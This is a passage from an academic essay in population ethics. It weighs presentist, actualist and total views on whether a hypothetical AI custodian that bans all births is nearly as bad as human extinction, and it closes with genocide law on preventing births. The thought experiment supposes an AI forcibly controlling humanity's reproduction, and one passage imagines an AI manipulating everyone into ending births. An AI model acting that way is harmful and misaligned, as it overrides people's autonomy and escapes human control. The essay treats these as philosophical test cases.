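A moderate necessitarian can condemn such policies by giving extra people some weight, but the weight has to be high. Beckstead discusses two medical programmes that Parfit imagined. One treats pregnant women to prevent a disability in children who will exist anyway. The other advises women to delay conception, so that different children are born without the disability. If each programme prevents a thousand cases, many people judge them equally good. Beckstead argues that extra people need a weight of at least one half, because on a lower weight the first programme would be better even if it prevented only half as many cases. At a weight of one half, with Sagan's future, sterile custody averts only about 0.0013 percent of the badness of extinction.

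### When the verdict depends on the choice

Actualism has difficulty with the ban itself, but it handles the original medical plan well. The children in that plan will in fact exist, so their lost years count at every time from today to thirty years from now.

If the custodian bans births, no later generations ever exist, and an actualist has only the living to consider. The ban is then close to harmless, since it is worse than fertile custody only in what the living lose by not having children. If the custodian allows births, the later generations are actual and their lives count in full. A ban would then have been a disaster, because it would have deprived the actual population of nearly everything of value in its history.

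The same pattern applies to the date of the ban. Whatever date the custodian chooses, no one who ever lives misses out on existence because of it. If the ban is immediate, there are no actual people who would have gained by being born later. If it comes after thirty years, 3.9 billion more people are actual, and an immediate ban would have deprived them of all the good in their lives. The grandchildren that the later ban prevents are never actual, so they don't count against it.

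Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, credits Gustaf Arrhenius, in his doctoral thesis, and Caspar Hare, in *Voices From Another World* (2007), with discussing how a verdict can depend on what the agent actually does. Hare distinguishes two versions of actualism. *Strong actualism* judges every option by how it affects the people who are in fact actual, so its verdict on the ban shifts with what the custodian does. *Weak actualism* judges each option by how it affects the people who would exist if the agent took that option. On the weak version, if childlessness leaves the living no worse off, the custodian may ban births or allow them, whichever it actually does.

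Philosophers disagree about whether the shifting verdict is a defect. Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, argues that it is not in itself paradoxical for an act's rightness to depend on whether someone performs it. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, accepts this dependence for happy lives. On his account, people are obliged to create a happy person if they do so but not if they don't, so nobody ever violates the obligation. He rejects the corresponding result for miserable lives. Strong actualism implies that creating a miserable person is permissible only if nobody does it, since the victim's suffering counts only if the victim exists. Spencer considers this a clear counterexample to strong actualism, because creating the miserable person seems wrong whether or not we create them.

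Even if the dependence is coherent, it gives the custodian little help, because the AI would have to know whether it will impose a ban before it could know whether the ban would be a catastrophe.

Gustafsson adds a problem about choices made in sequence. His example has two people, Alice and Bob, who can here represent people alive now and people born later. The custodian first decides whether to allow births and, if it does, later decides which group to favour. The numbers are levels of well-being.

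| What the custodian does | People alive now | People born later |
|---|---|---|
| Bans births at once | 3 | Never exist |
| Allows births, then favours the young | 2 | 5 |
| Allows births, then favours the old | 4 | 1 |

Once the young exist, an actualist who adds up well-being favours them, because 2 + 5 is more than 4 + 1. The custodian can foresee this. If it is in fact going to ban births, only people alive now are actual at the first decision, and they get 3 from a ban but would end up with 2 if it allowed births. So it bans births, even though the same people could have had 4 if it had allowed births and then favoured them. A strict presentist reaches the same result, because the young do not exist at the first decision but would exist at the second.

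### A few wretched lives among many good ones

In the cases so far, nearly all the children have had lives worth living. Suppose instead that fertile custody would give most children excellent lives, but that a few would have a painful disease that made their lives not worth living.

A strict symmetric presentist gives no weight to the lives of people not yet born, whether good or bad. Most living people would prefer to have children, so the presentist ranks fertile custody slightly higher. Most people would agree, but the presentist's reason is poor. In the Bliss or Hell Case, Arrhenius imagines two futures that are equally good for people alive now. In one, everyone born later has an excellent life. In the other, different people are born and all their lives are hellish. He uses the case against strict comparativism, but strict symmetric presentism also cannot rank the first future above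 the second.

Adding the asymmetry to a person-affecting view makes the hellish future count as bad, because bad lives then count in full. Beckstead's case Mostly Good or Extinction shows a problem with this. In one future, all but a very small percentage of people have excellent lives, and the rest have a disease that makes life not worth living. In the other, no people exist. The first future seems clearly better, but a strict person-affecting view with the asymmetry implies that it is worse, because the suffering counts against it and the excellent lives don't count in its favor.

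Applied to the custodies, this reasoning favors sterile custody, and the preference can become extreme. Suppose births continue at 130 million a year, one child in 10,000 has a wretched life, and each such life is as bad as ten ordinary life-years are good. Fertile custody then produces 13,000 wretched lives a year. Over a thousand years, their suffering is as bad as 130 million ordinary life-years are good, or about six days for each person now alive. If childlessness would harm the living by more than that, fertile custody is still better.

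Over ten million years, the suffering adds up to 1.3 trillion life-years, about four times the life-years that people now alive have left. No preference of theirs for having children could outweigh that. A strict presentist who accepts the asymmetry would have to rank fertile custody below both sterile custody and immediate killing, because killing prevents the suffering. An ordinary future with as many wretched lives would also rank below both. Plain presentism doesn't lead to this conclusion, so adding the asymmetry makes the view worse on this variant.

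Giving good future lives a little weight doesn't remove the problem. Beckstead considers a future in which 95 percent of people have good lives and 5 percent have lives as bad as the others are good. He weights the good lives at 5 percent and the bad ones in full. If a good life is worth 100, the average life contributes 0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25, so the future counts as bad overall.

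In general, such a future is bad once the ratio of bad lives to good ones exceeds the weight on good lives. On Sagan's figures, a weight of 1 in 1.4 million is low enough for sterile custody to avert 90 percent of the badness of extinction. At that weight, fewer than a hundred wretched children among 130 million births a year would make the whole future worse than nothing.

### Replies from defenders of the asymmetry

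Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Simon Knutsson holds that adding beings never makes things better in itself, that positive welfare does not exist, and that the best population size is zero. On his view, the excellent lives in Beckstead's future contain nothing that could make up for the disease. His position is consistent, but he rejects the judgment the example relies on, and few people drawn to the asymmetry by ordinary cases of having children would go that far.

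Another reply applies the asymmetry to each child's prospects at the outset. If every child has a 99.99 percent chance of a flourishing life, all of them have excellent prospects, so creating them is not bad even though a few will be unlucky. Beckstead objects that this treats a gamble as neutral when it could turn out badly and, by the defender's own standard, could not turn out well. He adds that the reply fails if a different child would exist in each possible outcome, since then no single child has the good prospects. This second objection applies to fertile custody if the disease is genetic and present from conception, because the children who have it never had a good chance of avoiding it.

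Frick, in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, traces much of the trouble to a "teleological" conception of well-being, which roughly treats well-being as a good we have reason to produce more of. If we instead care about well-being for the sake of the people who have it, the happiness of a child who never exists gives us no reason to create her. This explains the asymmetry for each child considered separately. If some children would be happy and others miserable, we also need a rule for whether the happiness of many can justify the misery of a few.

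Under one such rule, good lives could offset bad ones but never count in favour of a future. Fertile custody would then be neutral when most children flourish, and the two custodies would again be nearly equal. But as long as there were enough happy children, adding a miserable child would make no difference. Anyone who thinks there is a strong reason not to create a miserable life will find that hard to accept.

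The actualist defence does better here. If the custodian allows births, the happy and the wretched children all exist and count, and the happy lives far outweigh the wretched ones. If it bans births, neither group counts. Spencer's own version, *stable actualism*, requires an option to be best both for actual people and for the people who would exist if the agent took it. If well-being simply adds up across people, neither version requires the ban in a mostly good future.

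Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, argue that such theories fail to deliver the asymmetry in other cases. They imagine a woman, Wilma, with three options. If she stays childless, her well-being is 10. If she has a miserable child, hers is 12 and the child's is −1. If she first undergoes a cure, hers falls to 2 and the child has a happy life at 10. On these theories, having the miserable child is wrong because the two of them would have a total of 12 with the cure and have only 11 without it. Staying childless is also wrong, because Wilma is then the only one who exists and she would have been better off with the miserable child. The cure is therefore the only permissible option, so Wilma must give up most of her well-being to create a happy child.

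The custodian could face the same three options if the living badly wanted children and preventing the disease would be a heavy burden on them. An actualist would then forbid the ban and require births with the preventive treatment, which is more than the asymmetry was supposed to require.

### When sterile custody comes out nearly as good

The table compares custody without births to fertile custody under each view. Each entry assumes that childlessness harms living people only slightly. The result extends to a comparison with the ordinary future only if self-government also matters little to them.

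| View | When sterile custody is nearly as good |
|---|---|
| Strict symmetric presentism | Whenever the ban begins, and however good or bad later lives would be |
| Strict symmetric necessitarianism | As for presentism, if childlessness also costs little to anyone certain to be born |
| Strict symmetric comparativism | As for presentism, if childlessness also costs little to anyone born under both custodies |
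| Strong actualism | Only if the custodian does in fact ban births |
| Strict presentism with the asymmetry | Only if wretched lives would be extremely rare, or the future short |
| Moderate symmetric presentism | Only if the weight on future people is tiny, or the future short |

If births continue for ten million years and a wretched life is again as bad as ten good life-years, "extremely rare" means fewer than about one child in 400,000. Above that rate, the suffering exceeds a tenth of everything the living have left. A custodian with good enough medicine might keep the rate that low. If it could not, a strict presentist who accepts the asymmetry would think sterile custody much better than fertile custody.

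## Births ended by choice: does the verdict refute presentism?

A custodian that bans births takes something from living people who want children, so a presentist can always cite their loss to explain why the ban seems bad. Several philosophers have ruled out that explanation by imagining cases in which everyone alive chooses to end births and nobody regrets it.

### Endings in which nobody loses

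Parfit imagines a discovery that would let people live for a thousand years but leave them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. He asks whether this would be bad, and whether the people who chose it would have acted wrongly.

Some pessimists would answer no to both questions, because they think it wrong to inflict the suffering of a typical life on anyone. Some optimists would give the same answer for a different reason. They think most lives are worth living, but they accept two principles:

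- *The Narrow Telic Principle*: an outcome cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for someone.
- *The Narrow Deontic Principle*: an act cannot be wrong unless it is worse for someone.

If nobody has children, there are no later people for whom that could be worse. Presentism implies the same verdict more directly, because it doesn't count later people.

The case is awkward partly because the living gain so much. If they live a thousand years each, 8.3 billion people would live 8.3 trillion life-years, about 25 times what they have left now. A population of ten billion would take 830 years to live as many. So if all these years are equally good, then on the total view the choice is better whenever humanity would otherwise have died out within 830 years. With Sagan's ten-million-year future, the loss is roughly 6,000 times the gain.

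Beckstead makes the gain much smaller. In his case Voluntary Extinction, everyone decides together to have no children, which upsets nobody and leaves everyone a little better off. Unlike his sterilising virus, the decision frustrates nobody's wish for children or for civilisation to go on. If the gain is worth one extra year of life to each person, it totals 8.3 billion life-years, about as many as a population of ten billion would live in ten months.

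In a harsher version, everyone alive is sterilised and then uses up the planet's resources before the last of them dies, all because this makes them happier. The alternative is a future utopia, but a view that ignores future people gives the living no reason to forgo even a small benefit for its sake. Using up the resources adds nothing to the loss of human lives, since after the sterilisation there would be no later people to use them. Anyone who finds this version worse than Beckstead's may be reacting to the greed or to what happens to other species, so his gentler case is the better test.

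### The argument

The case against strict presentism runs as follows:

1. If strict presentism is true, an ending that everyone alive chooses, and that leaves none of them worse off, is no worse than humanity's continuing.
2. Such an ending is much worse than humanity's continuing, provided that future lives would be good.
3. Therefore strict presentism is false.

The first premise assumes that only well-being makes outcomes better or worse. A presentist about well-being could also believe that humanity's existence has a value of its own, and so regret humanity's extinction. Without that belief, presentism ranks Voluntary Extinction above an ordinary future, because everyone it counts is better off. The same is true of strict necessitarianism and strict comparativism, and of strong actualism if people actually stop having children.

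The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and the support for that premise is of mixed quality. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But Sidgwick was a utilitarian who judged conduct by the total happiness it produced. His verdict follows from that theory, which presentists already reject, so it gives them little new reason to doubt their view.

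Larry Temkin's view is better evidence, because he believes that several different things make outcomes good and does not simply add up well-being. According to Beckstead, Temkin thinks Voluntary Extinction would be bad despite the benefits to the living. In *Is living longer living better?* (2008), Temkin also recommends favouring ongoing reproduction over immortality, which is very nearly the choice in Parfit's case. But he discusses worries there about immortality itself and about how a society of extremely long-lived people would work, and a person could share his preference for new births mainly because of those worries.

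Parfit thinks the ending would probably be very much worse because of what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years, on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy. He calls the two narrow principles deeply mistaken, though not obviously so, and he has a separate case against them that does not involve extinction. In it, Clare knows that a child she conceives now would die at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait, although conceiving now would not be worse for anyone.

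Clare's case seriously weakens the narrow principles, but it doesn't establish the second premise. It concerns *which* child should exist, and someone can agree that Clare should wait and still think nothing is lost if she has no child at all. Parfit says that some people find it plausible that extra good lives do not make things better, while others disagree or have no view.

To close this gap, Parfit borrows an idea from McMahan. Being brought into existence with a good life is an *existential benefit*, meaning that it is good for the person even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Parfit then proposes the Wide Principle, on which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even when the people who would benefit are different. The thousand-year lives are good for those who live them, but humanity's survival would have been far better for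 a very large number of others. Parfit can therefore condemn the ending by appealing only to what is good for people. His argument still depends on accepting that a benefit can count against an outcome in which nobody exists to miss it.

Beckstead relies mostly on the intuition itself. He adds that person-affecting views' verdicts about extinction look like unintended side effects of trying to fit a narrow range of judgements, mostly about having children. He checks five types of view against twelve kinds of problem. Strict symmetric views have clear trouble with seven, while views that count everyone equally have clear trouble with one. He concedes that the choice of cases can bias such a tally.

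The agreement between these philosophers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Temkin supervised Beckstead's dissertation and both Parfit and McMahan advised on it. People outside this circle may react differently, which surveys can test.

### Accepting that nothing is lost

Jan Narveson, the source of the slogan about making people happy, rejects the second premise. He thinks it would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children, even if humanity died out, so nobody has a duty to keep humanity going. Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, reaches the same verdict about an AI that persuades everyone to stop having children. If the AI's arguments are good and nobody is coerced, an equivalence theorist has no objection to the resulting extinction. Such a theorist can still regard a violent extinction as the worst catastrophe, because no other could have as many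 victims.

The persuasion case is a less clear test than Voluntary Extinction. The AI has superhuman powers of social manipulation, and if it could have talked people into anything, their agreement is little evidence of how good its arguments were. An equivalence theorist could then object to the deception, but not to human extinction itself.

This position is more plausible than its bleakness suggests. Suppose one couple chooses to remain childless and nobody minds. Few people would say this makes the world worse. Then a second couple makes the same choice, then a third, until every couple has. None of these choices harms anyone, and neither does the whole series, so a defender of the second premise has to explain why the outcome is bad. On the total view, each happy child who could have been born but wasn't is a loss, so the first couple's choice already made things slightly worse, other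 things equal. Many people who are horrified by extinction don't believe that. They could say instead that things become worse only when humanity is about to end, but then the number of missing lives is no longer their whole explanation.

Parfit takes seriously a related idea he calls the No Complainants Claim, that an act cannot be wrong unless it wrongs someone. He replies, as Beckstead does to the appeal to victims, that people who come to exist with good lives have reason to be grateful. It may matter more to avoid giving people grounds for regret than to give them grounds for gratitude, but he thinks this is only a difference of degree.

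Another objection compares extinction to death. Death can be a tragedy because continued life would have been much better, even though the dead person is not in any condition, good or bad. Extinction might be bad in the same comparative way. The analogy does show that a loss can occur without anyone experiencing it. But death takes future years from someone who has already lived, while Voluntary Extinction takes no years from anybody, so an equivalence theorist can accept that death is a loss and deny that Voluntary Extinction is one.

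Anyone who gives this reply must accept that, if the living fare equally well either way, millions of years of flourishing would be no better than a lifeless planet. This belief is consistent, and Narveson and Torres do not find it embarrassing.

### The gap in McMahan's explanation

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends a restricted form of neutrality by examining McMahan's opposing view. McMahan believes that human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes, and he tries to explain why. He starts with an example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a pill gives everyone alive the best life they could have but makes them infertile. In Roberts's numbers, existing people have a well-being of 10 if they all take the pill. If many refuse it, existing people have a well-being of 8, and a great many later people also live, with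 a well-being of 10.

Everyone who exists gains from the pill. If taking it nevertheless makes things worse, the explanation must have something to do with the people who never exist. McMahan therefore makes three claims:

- Merely possible people matter for their own sake, and not only as contributions to a total.
- They matter whether or not they ever become actual.
- Coming into existence with a good life is a benefit to the person who has it.

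Roberts accepts all three but argues that McMahan also needs the claim that a missed benefit counts against an outcome even if the person who misses it never exists in that outcome. Roberts instead proposes the *loss distinction thesis*, on which a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it does or will exist in that outcome. On this view, when a car hits a child, the child's loss counts in full, but failing to conceive a child who would have been happy does not make the outcome worse, even if that child missed something.

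McMahan has two arguments that might rule this thesis out. One is that if a wretched child's interests give us a reason not to create her, then by parity a happy child's interests should give us a reason to create her. Roberts answers that the cases are relevantly different because the wretched child exists in the world where things go badly for her, while the happy child does not exist in the world where she misses out.

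The other argument concerns a distant planet that we could populate. Most of the settlers would have good lives, but a smaller number are statistically certain to have bad ones. As in Mostly Good or Extinction, the asymmetry seems to rule out populating the planet, and McMahan finds this implication unacceptable. Roberts agrees that we may populate it, but on the ground that every possible settler has excellent prospects. This is a form of the appeal to prospects that Beckstead attacks.

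Roberts then concedes that although populating the planet is permissible, the populated world, with its miserable minority, is a worse outcome than the empty one. A long human future will also contain some miserable lives, so by the same reasoning it would be a worse outcome than Voluntary Extinction, even if people were free to bring that future about. Roberts's view of how good the outcomes are, as opposed to what people may do, is therefore much harsher than the word "neutrality" suggests.

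Roberts shows that McMahan's three claims do not entail that extinction is bad, but it does not follow that extinction isn't bad. Someone certain that Glover's pill would make things worse can treat that judgement as evidence against the loss distinction thesis, just as nearly everyone treats the wretched child as evidence against strict symmetric views. Roberts would call this begging the question, but philosophers routinely test principles against firm judgements about cases. It is fairer to ask how firm this judgement is. Roberts doubts that people can really imagine getting well-being from a pill, or being content in a world with no babies, and those doubts apply to Voluntary Extinction too.

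### Giving future people a small weight

Many people want to hold both that the living have priority and that Voluntary Extinction would be terrible. Giving future people a small weight seems to allow both views. We would have strong reasons to help people who exist and weaker reasons to add good lives to the world. Having another baby would then be no substitute for saving a drowning child, but the loss of all later generations would still be enormous.

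This reply gives up strict presentism and accepts the second premise. Its difficulties arise in smaller cases, where Beckstead argues that every choice of weight has bad results.

His case Sight or Paid Pregnancy most favours giving new lives a low weight. A philanthropist can either pay for surgery that restores the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have. The children would have good lives. If new lives count in full, the philanthropist could reason that paying for the children is better, because they will gain sight and everything else a good life offers. Most people would pay for the surgery. Suppose restored sight raises a person's well-being by a fifth for forty years, which makes it worth eight life-years, and a new life lasts 74 years. The surgery is then better only if new lives have a weight below about 0.11.

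Other cases call for a higher weight. Parfit's two medical programmes, one of which changes which children are conceived, seem to require a weight of at least one half. Beckstead adds Disease Now or Disease Later, in which a non-fatal disease will strike either people alive today or a larger number of people in the future. The choice affects which future people exist, and all of them will have lives worth living. At a weight of 0.1, it would be better to let the disease strike later even if it harmed nine times as many people. No single weight gives the intuitive answer in all of these cases. A weight of one half still favours the paid pregnancies, and a weight close to one hardly differs from the total view.

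Giving new lives a low weight also creates a problem with bad lives. If the low weight applies to them too, then at 5 percent it would be better to create a child in agony than to let an existing person suffer anything more than a twentieth as bad. If bad lives count in full, the view implies that a future can be bad even when the great majority flourish, as in Beckstead's example, where 95 percent of lives are good.

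Roberts quotes McMahan, who noticed a similar dilemma in his own position. If the reason to create a well-off person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe. If it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept.

The second half of this dilemma is easier to answer. Saving a stranger who badly needs a kidney would do real good, but nobody is obliged to donate one, and pregnancy is at least as hard on the body. Beckstead adds that having children is demanding and not an especially effective way of doing good. On these replies, a new life can have value without anyone having a duty to create it. They don't help with Sight or Paid Pregnancy, though, because the philanthropist is only deciding how to spend money and the couples are willing.

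Roberts objects that people who give missing lives a reduced weight rarely say how many of those lives would outweigh one ordinary loss. If the number is twenty, could someone make up for mistreating an existing child by bringing twenty happy children into existence? A defender can reply that mistreating a child violates her rights, whatever happens to the total. That would rule out the trade, but the defender still wouldn't have said how many missing lives outweigh an ordinary loss.

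None of this helps a strict presentist, who gives future people zero weight, the lowest weight of all. Zero weight gives the right answer in Sight or Paid Pregnancy but the wrong one in Voluntary Extinction. It also does worse than a low positive weight in Disease Now or Disease Later, where it would let any number of future people fall ill to spare one person now.

### Extinction without a duty to create happy people

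Pummer agrees that we should avoid extinction. He rejects only the usual explanation, that the happiness of possible future people is a source of moral pressure to avoid it.

He distinguishes *requiring* reasons, which tend to make an act obligatory, from *permitting* reasons, which can make an act acceptable despite opposing reasons but do not help to make it obligatory. The suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, and the happiness gives us a permitting reason to create it. Suppose Amy would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. Her suffering counts against creating her, but her happiness is enough to make creating her permissible. Nothing requires us to create her, because if she never exists, she can have no "ghostly" complaint.

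This suggests that in Voluntary Extinction people may have children or decline to. The case involves none of the usual reasons to prevent extinction, such as deaths and suffering, and future happiness does not create a requirement to prevent it. Pummer's view therefore agrees with Narveson's about what people must do. But Pummer's theory is about which acts are right or wrong, and he takes no position on which outcomes are better. He could accept that Voluntary Extinction is a much worse outcome and still deny that the people who choose it do wrong, since he thinks that making the world better is never in itself morally required.

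So this reply fails to defend presentism as a ranking of outcomes, because it answers Parfit's question about wrongdoing but not his question about whether the ending would be bad.

Parfit's own case for wrongdoing is also weaker here than in Clare's example. He argues, against the Narrow Deontic Principle, that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some alternative would be worse for nobody, violate no rights and have no other moral flaw. Clare has such an alternative if waiting would be no worse for her, but people in Voluntary Extinction do not, because having children would leave each of them slightly worse off. In the thousand-year case, the alternative would shorten their lives by more than nine centuries. To show that they act wrongly, Parfit would also need a principle about how much people must give up for the sake of those who would otherwise never exist.

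### What the total view asks of the living

That question is a serious problem for *total utilitarianism*, which combines the total view with a duty always to bring about the best outcome. Pummer points out that it could require us to let every living person suffer enormous losses so that the far future contains a great many happy people. It would require the same sacrifice to raise their number from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰, even though humanity would survive and flourish either way.

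A reversal of Voluntary Extinction shows how much total utilitarianism can demand of existing people. Suppose the Earth will vaporise next year and kill everyone painlessly. People can prevent this and secure another thousand generations, but only if every person alive endures suffering slightly worse than a painless death. If ten billion people are alive at a time and a generation lasts 25 years, the future they would save contains about 750 times as many life-years as they have left themselves. Total utilitarianism implies that they must endure the suffering, but many people who think Voluntary Extinction would be a disaster would hesitate to agree.

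Total utilitarianism can be just as demanding when the chance of creating people is small. In Pummer's Future People Lottery, the same resources can either save a hundred existing people for certain or provide a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10²⁰ happy people. The lottery yields a hundred billion new lives on average, so a total utilitarian must let the hundred people die. Pummer's view does not require this. Whether it permits the gamble depends on how permitting reasons add up across people and probabilities, which he leaves open.

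These are strong objections to a duty to maximise, but weaker objections to the second premise, which is only that one outcome is much worse than another. A person can think it would be far better if humanity continued, and also that nobody has to endure torment to ensure it. Sight or Paid Pregnancy is harder to answer, because there the total view seems wrong even about which outcome is better.

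The premise does not depend on the total view. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that some philosophers explain the importance of preventing extinction by the number of flourishing lives it would make possible, while others appeal to conserving humanity as something valuable that already exists. A presentist who refutes the total view must still answer the appeal to conservation.

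Ignoring future people does not solve the problem of the repugnant conclusion either. *Puzzles for Everyone* points out that the same problem arises within a single life. An immensely long life of barely pleasant moments can contain more total well-being than a century of joy, yet most people would prefer the century. Being neutral about all future moments of life is no solution, because continuing to live would then have no value. The people in Parfit's thousand-year case would face the problem themselves if their extra centuries were dull enough. A solution that works for one life may also work for populations, but presentism does not provide one.

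### How far the refutation reaches

Anyone confident that Voluntary Extinction would be worse than an ordinary future has to reject strict presentism, at least if well-being is all that matters. The alternative is to agree with Narveson that nothing would be lost.

Of those options, rejecting strict presentism looks more reasonable. The person-affecting argument supports strict presentism only indirectly and has trouble with wretched lives. Strict presentism also justifies taking twenty years from children who are certain to be born. An equivalence view that counts everyone who will in fact live avoids that last fault, so it is harder to refute. The argument against it rests almost entirely on the intuition about the ending.

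The argument also leaves open how much future people count, and a very small weight satisfies part of the second premise. If the living each gain the equivalent of one year, Voluntary Extinction is worse than Sagan's future at any weight above about 1 in 6 million. At a weight of about 1 in 1.4 million, more than four times that threshold, sterile custody still averts 90 percent of the badness of extinction. So someone could believe that it would be worse if humanity chose to end, and also that a custodian which banned births but let everyone live out their lives had prevented most of what is bad about extinction.

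At that weight, losing ten million years of human history is as bad as each person now alive losing about four and a half years of life. Few people who call Voluntary Extinction *much* worse have so small a loss in mind. But their verdict implies that sterile custody is almost as bad as killing everyone only if the lost future outweighs the remaining lives of all 8.3 billion people many times over. The intuition that something terrible has happened is not enough to show that it does.

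## Births ended by force: what presentism can condemn

Unlike Voluntary Extinction, sterile custody is forced on people, many of whom want children. A presentist can object on their behalf, but this objection may not cover everything bad about the ban.

### A virus that only sterilises

In a case Beckstead calls Mass Sterilization, terrorists release a sterilising virus, which also ends births by force but involves no AI. He concedes that person-affecting views can explain why the terrorists act wrongly, since many living people have an interest in having children or in human civilisation going on, and the virus defeats both interests. But he thinks this explanation is incomplete because it leaves out that the end of civilisation is a great loss in itself.

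A strict presentist will answer that there is no further loss to leave out. Mass Sterilization can't settle this, because everyone condemns the terrorists and the theories differ only in the reasons they give. One way to distinguish the theories is to keep the force and change the number of victims.

Suppose a weaker strain of the virus leaves one person in a hundred fertile. If the number of those 83 million people and their descendants grew by 2 percent a year, it would reach 8.3 billion after about 230 years. This is Parfit's comparison between losing 99 percent and losing everyone, with infertility in place of death. If only the wish for children mattered, the full-strength virus would be about 1 percent worse than the weaker one, but on the total view it would be enormously worse.

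A strict presentist can agree that the last 1 percent matters far more than the others, because only the full-strength virus defeats the wish that humanity should continue. It does so for everyone who has that wish, including people who never wanted children themselves. How much more the last 1 percent matters depends on how strongly living people care. If each of them would give up a year of life to keep humanity going, the wish is worth 8.3 billion life-years, while Sagan's future contains about six million times as many.

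### A serious wrong with a tolerable outcome

Suppose a surgeon sterilises an unconscious patient without asking her. She never wanted children, and she never finds out. Her life goes exactly as it would have otherwise, but the surgeon has still seriously wronged her. He has violated her *reproductive autonomy*, her authority to decide whether and when to have children, even though she would never have chosen to have any.

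The custodian takes that decision away from everyone alive. A strict presentist can call this one of the worst wrongs in history and still rank the outcome close to an ordinary future, because the ranking depends on how well people's lives go, and under sterile custody they may go fairly well. Ordinary morality often judges an act more harshly than its outcome, so this position is less evasive than it may sound. Someone who fires at a stranger and misses has done something terrible, even if the stranger never notices.

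Some philosophers think that wrongs make an outcome worse, in addition to any harm they do. A presentist who agrees can count sterile custody as worse because it forcibly prevents people from having children. If that violation is as bad for each person as losing four of their 40 remaining years, sterile custody averts about 90 percent of extinction's badness instead of 100 percent. The violation alone would have to be as bad as losing all 40 years to make sterile custody as bad as immediate killing, and few people would rather die today than live out their lives unable to have children. Immediate killing also wrongs everyone alive, so a consistent presentist would have to count that wrong too.

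A presentist who condemns the custodian still disagrees sharply with the total view about what to do. Suppose people can resist the custodian, which will lift the ban if they succeed and kill everyone immediately if they fail. Suppose also that the ban is as bad for each living person as losing a tenth of their remaining years. A strict presentist who looks only at outcomes would resist if the risk of failure was below 10 percent. On the total view, with Sagan's future, people should resist even at a risk of up to about 99.9994 percent. A presentist who thinks people should stand up to injustice might accept a risk above 10 percent, but hardly a near-certainty that everyone will die.

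### Objections that living people can make

A theory of right and wrong doesn't need to rank outcomes. *Contractualism*, best known from the work of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. People must object on their own behalf, and contractualists compare objections one person at a time instead of adding them up.

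Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies contractualism to four possible reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause various psychological traumas.

She argues that a contractualist can count only the pain, death and psychological trauma of existing people as objections. People who are never born cannot reject a principle. The loss of civilisation may be regrettable, but it is not in itself an objection that anyone has on their own behalf. If it distresses the living, a contractualist can count their distress as trauma.

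The virus in Mass Sterilization kills nobody and need not hurt, so trauma is the only reason on her list that clearly applies. Trauma alone seems too little to condemn a ban on births, because a custodian with good enough drugs could keep everyone calm, and then nothing on the list would count against the ban.

Contractualism also gives grounds for objecting to sterilisation, which the list leaves out because it covers only what is wrong with extinction. Anyone could reasonably reject a principle that let others sterilise them at will, whether or not it would upset them, because people have good reason to want to make that decision themselves. A contractualist can therefore condemn the drugged ban for the same reason as the surgeon's operation.

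But this objection is just as strong if the custodian sterilises a single town. Contractualists don't add up objections, so sterilising everyone is worse only if it is worse for some individual. She might, for instance, despair when she learns that nobody will come after her. If the drugs also prevent that despair, a contractualist has no stronger objection to a ban that ends humanity than to a ban in one town.

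Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the exclusion of people who are never born. They reply to Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, arguing that neither theory rules out an "existential" claim, a claim to come into existence. If Parfit, on whom they draw, is right that coming into existence can be a benefit, a contractualist might object to the ban for the sake of the children it prevents.

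But a successful ban leaves nobody who holds such a claim. A contractualist could let possible people object anyway, but then a couple who decide against having a child would also face an objection. The couple could usually answer it by pointing to the burdens of pregnancy and parenthood, so existential claims would not force anyone to have children. Couples would still have to justify an ordinary private decision to a person who never exists. Many people attracted to contractualism would find that harder to accept than a purely person-affecting account of the ban.

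### Genocide without killing

The law offers a more concrete test, because lawyers have had to decide what is wrong with preventing births when nobody dies. The United Nations' 1948 Genocide Convention protects groups defined by nationality, ethnicity, race or religion. It lists five kinds of act that count as genocide if the perpetrator means to wipe out all or part of a protected group "as such". One of these acts, in Article II(d), is "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group".

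The Case Matrix Network, a legal research organisation, has collected rulings by the international tribunal for Rwanda on what counts as a measure to prevent births. The judges listed enforced sterilisation, forced birth control, separation of the sexes and bans on marriage, and held that the measures could be mental as well as physical. A custodian would therefore not escape the definition by using threats instead of surgery.

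Read literally, the Convention may not cover sterile custody. The custodian would end every nation, ethnicity and religion, but it would not target anyone for belonging to one of them, and humanity as a whole is not a protected group. So a ban on births among one people could be genocide even if a ban on all births was not. The law's reasoning about smaller cases is more useful here.

The Uyghur Tribunal's *Judgment* (2021) provides the clearest of these. It concerns China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-western region of Xinjiang. The Tribunal was a people's tribunal, a panel of private citizens with no authority from any state and no power to punish anyone. The barrister Geoffrey Nice set it up in London at the request of the president of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation that provided the initial funding.

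Its evidence on births included official statistics, leaked documents and testimony:

- In 2018, Xinjiang fitted 963 intrauterine devices per 100,000 people, after subtracting removals, compared with 21.5 in China as a whole.
- Plans for 2019 in two southern counties called for sterilising about 14 and 34 percent of women of childbearing age.
- Witnesses described forced abortions, some of them close to term.
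- In 29 counties with indigenous majorities, the birth rate fell by 58.5 percent from its 2011–2015 average.

The researcher Adrian Zenz estimated that by 2040 there would be 2.6 to 4.6 million fewer Uyghurs than there would have been without these policies. The panel accepted this as a broad and imprecise range.

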